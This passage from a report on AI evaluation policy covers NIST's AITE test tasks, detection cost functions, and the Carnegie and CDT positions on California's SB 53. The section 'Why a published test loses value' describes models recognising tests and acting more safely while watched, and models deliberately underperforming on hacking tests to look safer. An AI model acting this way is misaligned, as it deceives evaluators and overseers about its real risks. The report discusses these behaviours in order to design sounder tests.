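| Interpreting measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking images of variations in human genes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

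A detection cost function combines misses and false alarms into one figure and gives each a weight. The weights play the same role as λ in the earlier examples. A fire service that worries mainly about missed fires may therefore disagree with the official ranking even if every measurement is correct.

AITE fixes the property, metric and procedure for each task, and it has no pass mark. NIST warns in its *FAQs* not to expect results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, although some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tasks. NIST also doesn't endorse the products it tests, so a vendor that advertised its leaderboard position as government approval would be misleading its customers.

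The housing office might benefit more from supplying data than from reading the leaderboard. If NIST accepted a set of past benefit applications as a task, the city could compare leading models on cases like its own without building a test system. NIST treats submitted data as controlled unclassified information, but the city would still have to check whether privacy law let it share the files. The platform currently takes very few new tasks, though NIST aims to have hundreds eventually. NIST chooses tasks by how easy they are to add and how much effect they might have.

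### Why a published test loses value

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of real conversations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 800 of 1,000 test conversations, it will give dangerous advice in about 10 of the other 200, so the testers will report a rate of 1%. The model would then pass a test with a 2% limit. As with the fog images, more test cases of the same kind would not correct the error.

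A fixed, published test is especially easy for models to recognise, and it becomes easier each year as copies of the questions and discussions of them spread across the internet and into the next model's training data. A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, such as a set of hacking tasks, and so look safer than it is.

Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does, stops a model from memorising the answers. It only partly prevents the model from recognising that it is being tested, because a new question can still look like an exam. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by building cases from real conversations, with personal details removed, and by replacing them often. They can also compare test results with what monitoring finds after release, and treat a large gap as a reason to distrust the test.

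A drafter can still publish the rest of the test, including how many attempts the model gets and what limit applies. But outsiders can't check secret cases, so an independent assessor has to. This is another reason to settle assessors' rights early.

### What to fix now, according to Carnegie and CDT

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest defence of the Californian approach. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The paper proposes letting companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims.

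Of the four elements, this approach fixes the duty to report and lets developers choose the metric, procedure and pass mark for now. It resembles the proposal by Schuett and colleagues to start with principles and turn them into rules later, but puts more weight on collecting evidence for those rules. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. In their view, the state also still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws.

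Some of the people involved have an interest in the result. One contributor works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, which could gain from a larger market for assessment. Another moved to Anthropic after finishing the work, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The reasoning doesn't depend on any of them, but a reader may want to look more closely at how much it relies on trust in companies.

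The plan's weak point is probably that California may not be able to compare companies' results. One company might report its hacking score after a single attempt at each task, and another after five. The state could prevent this by requiring every company to report in its framework the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the effort testers put in, without setting a pass mark or prescribing a particular test. Comparable results would make it much easier to write a sensible limit later.

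The Center for Democracy and Technology also sees value in outside assessment, which can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it is more worried that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

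The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, says in *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) that frontier AI exposes the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs emerging risks.

Carnegie and CDT differ mainly over which harms to address first. SB 53, which Carnegie wants to see work, deals with catastrophes. If the housing adviser wrongly turned away 2,000 families, there might be no deaths, the losses would be far below $1 billion, and the law's catastrophic-risk duties would not apply. CDT's view of the purpose of assessment implies that a scheme should not overlook those families. A state could require the model's developer to assess hacking and weapons risks and the city to assess the advice it gives. The city would then need money and staff for a test that no frontier developer can do on its behalf.
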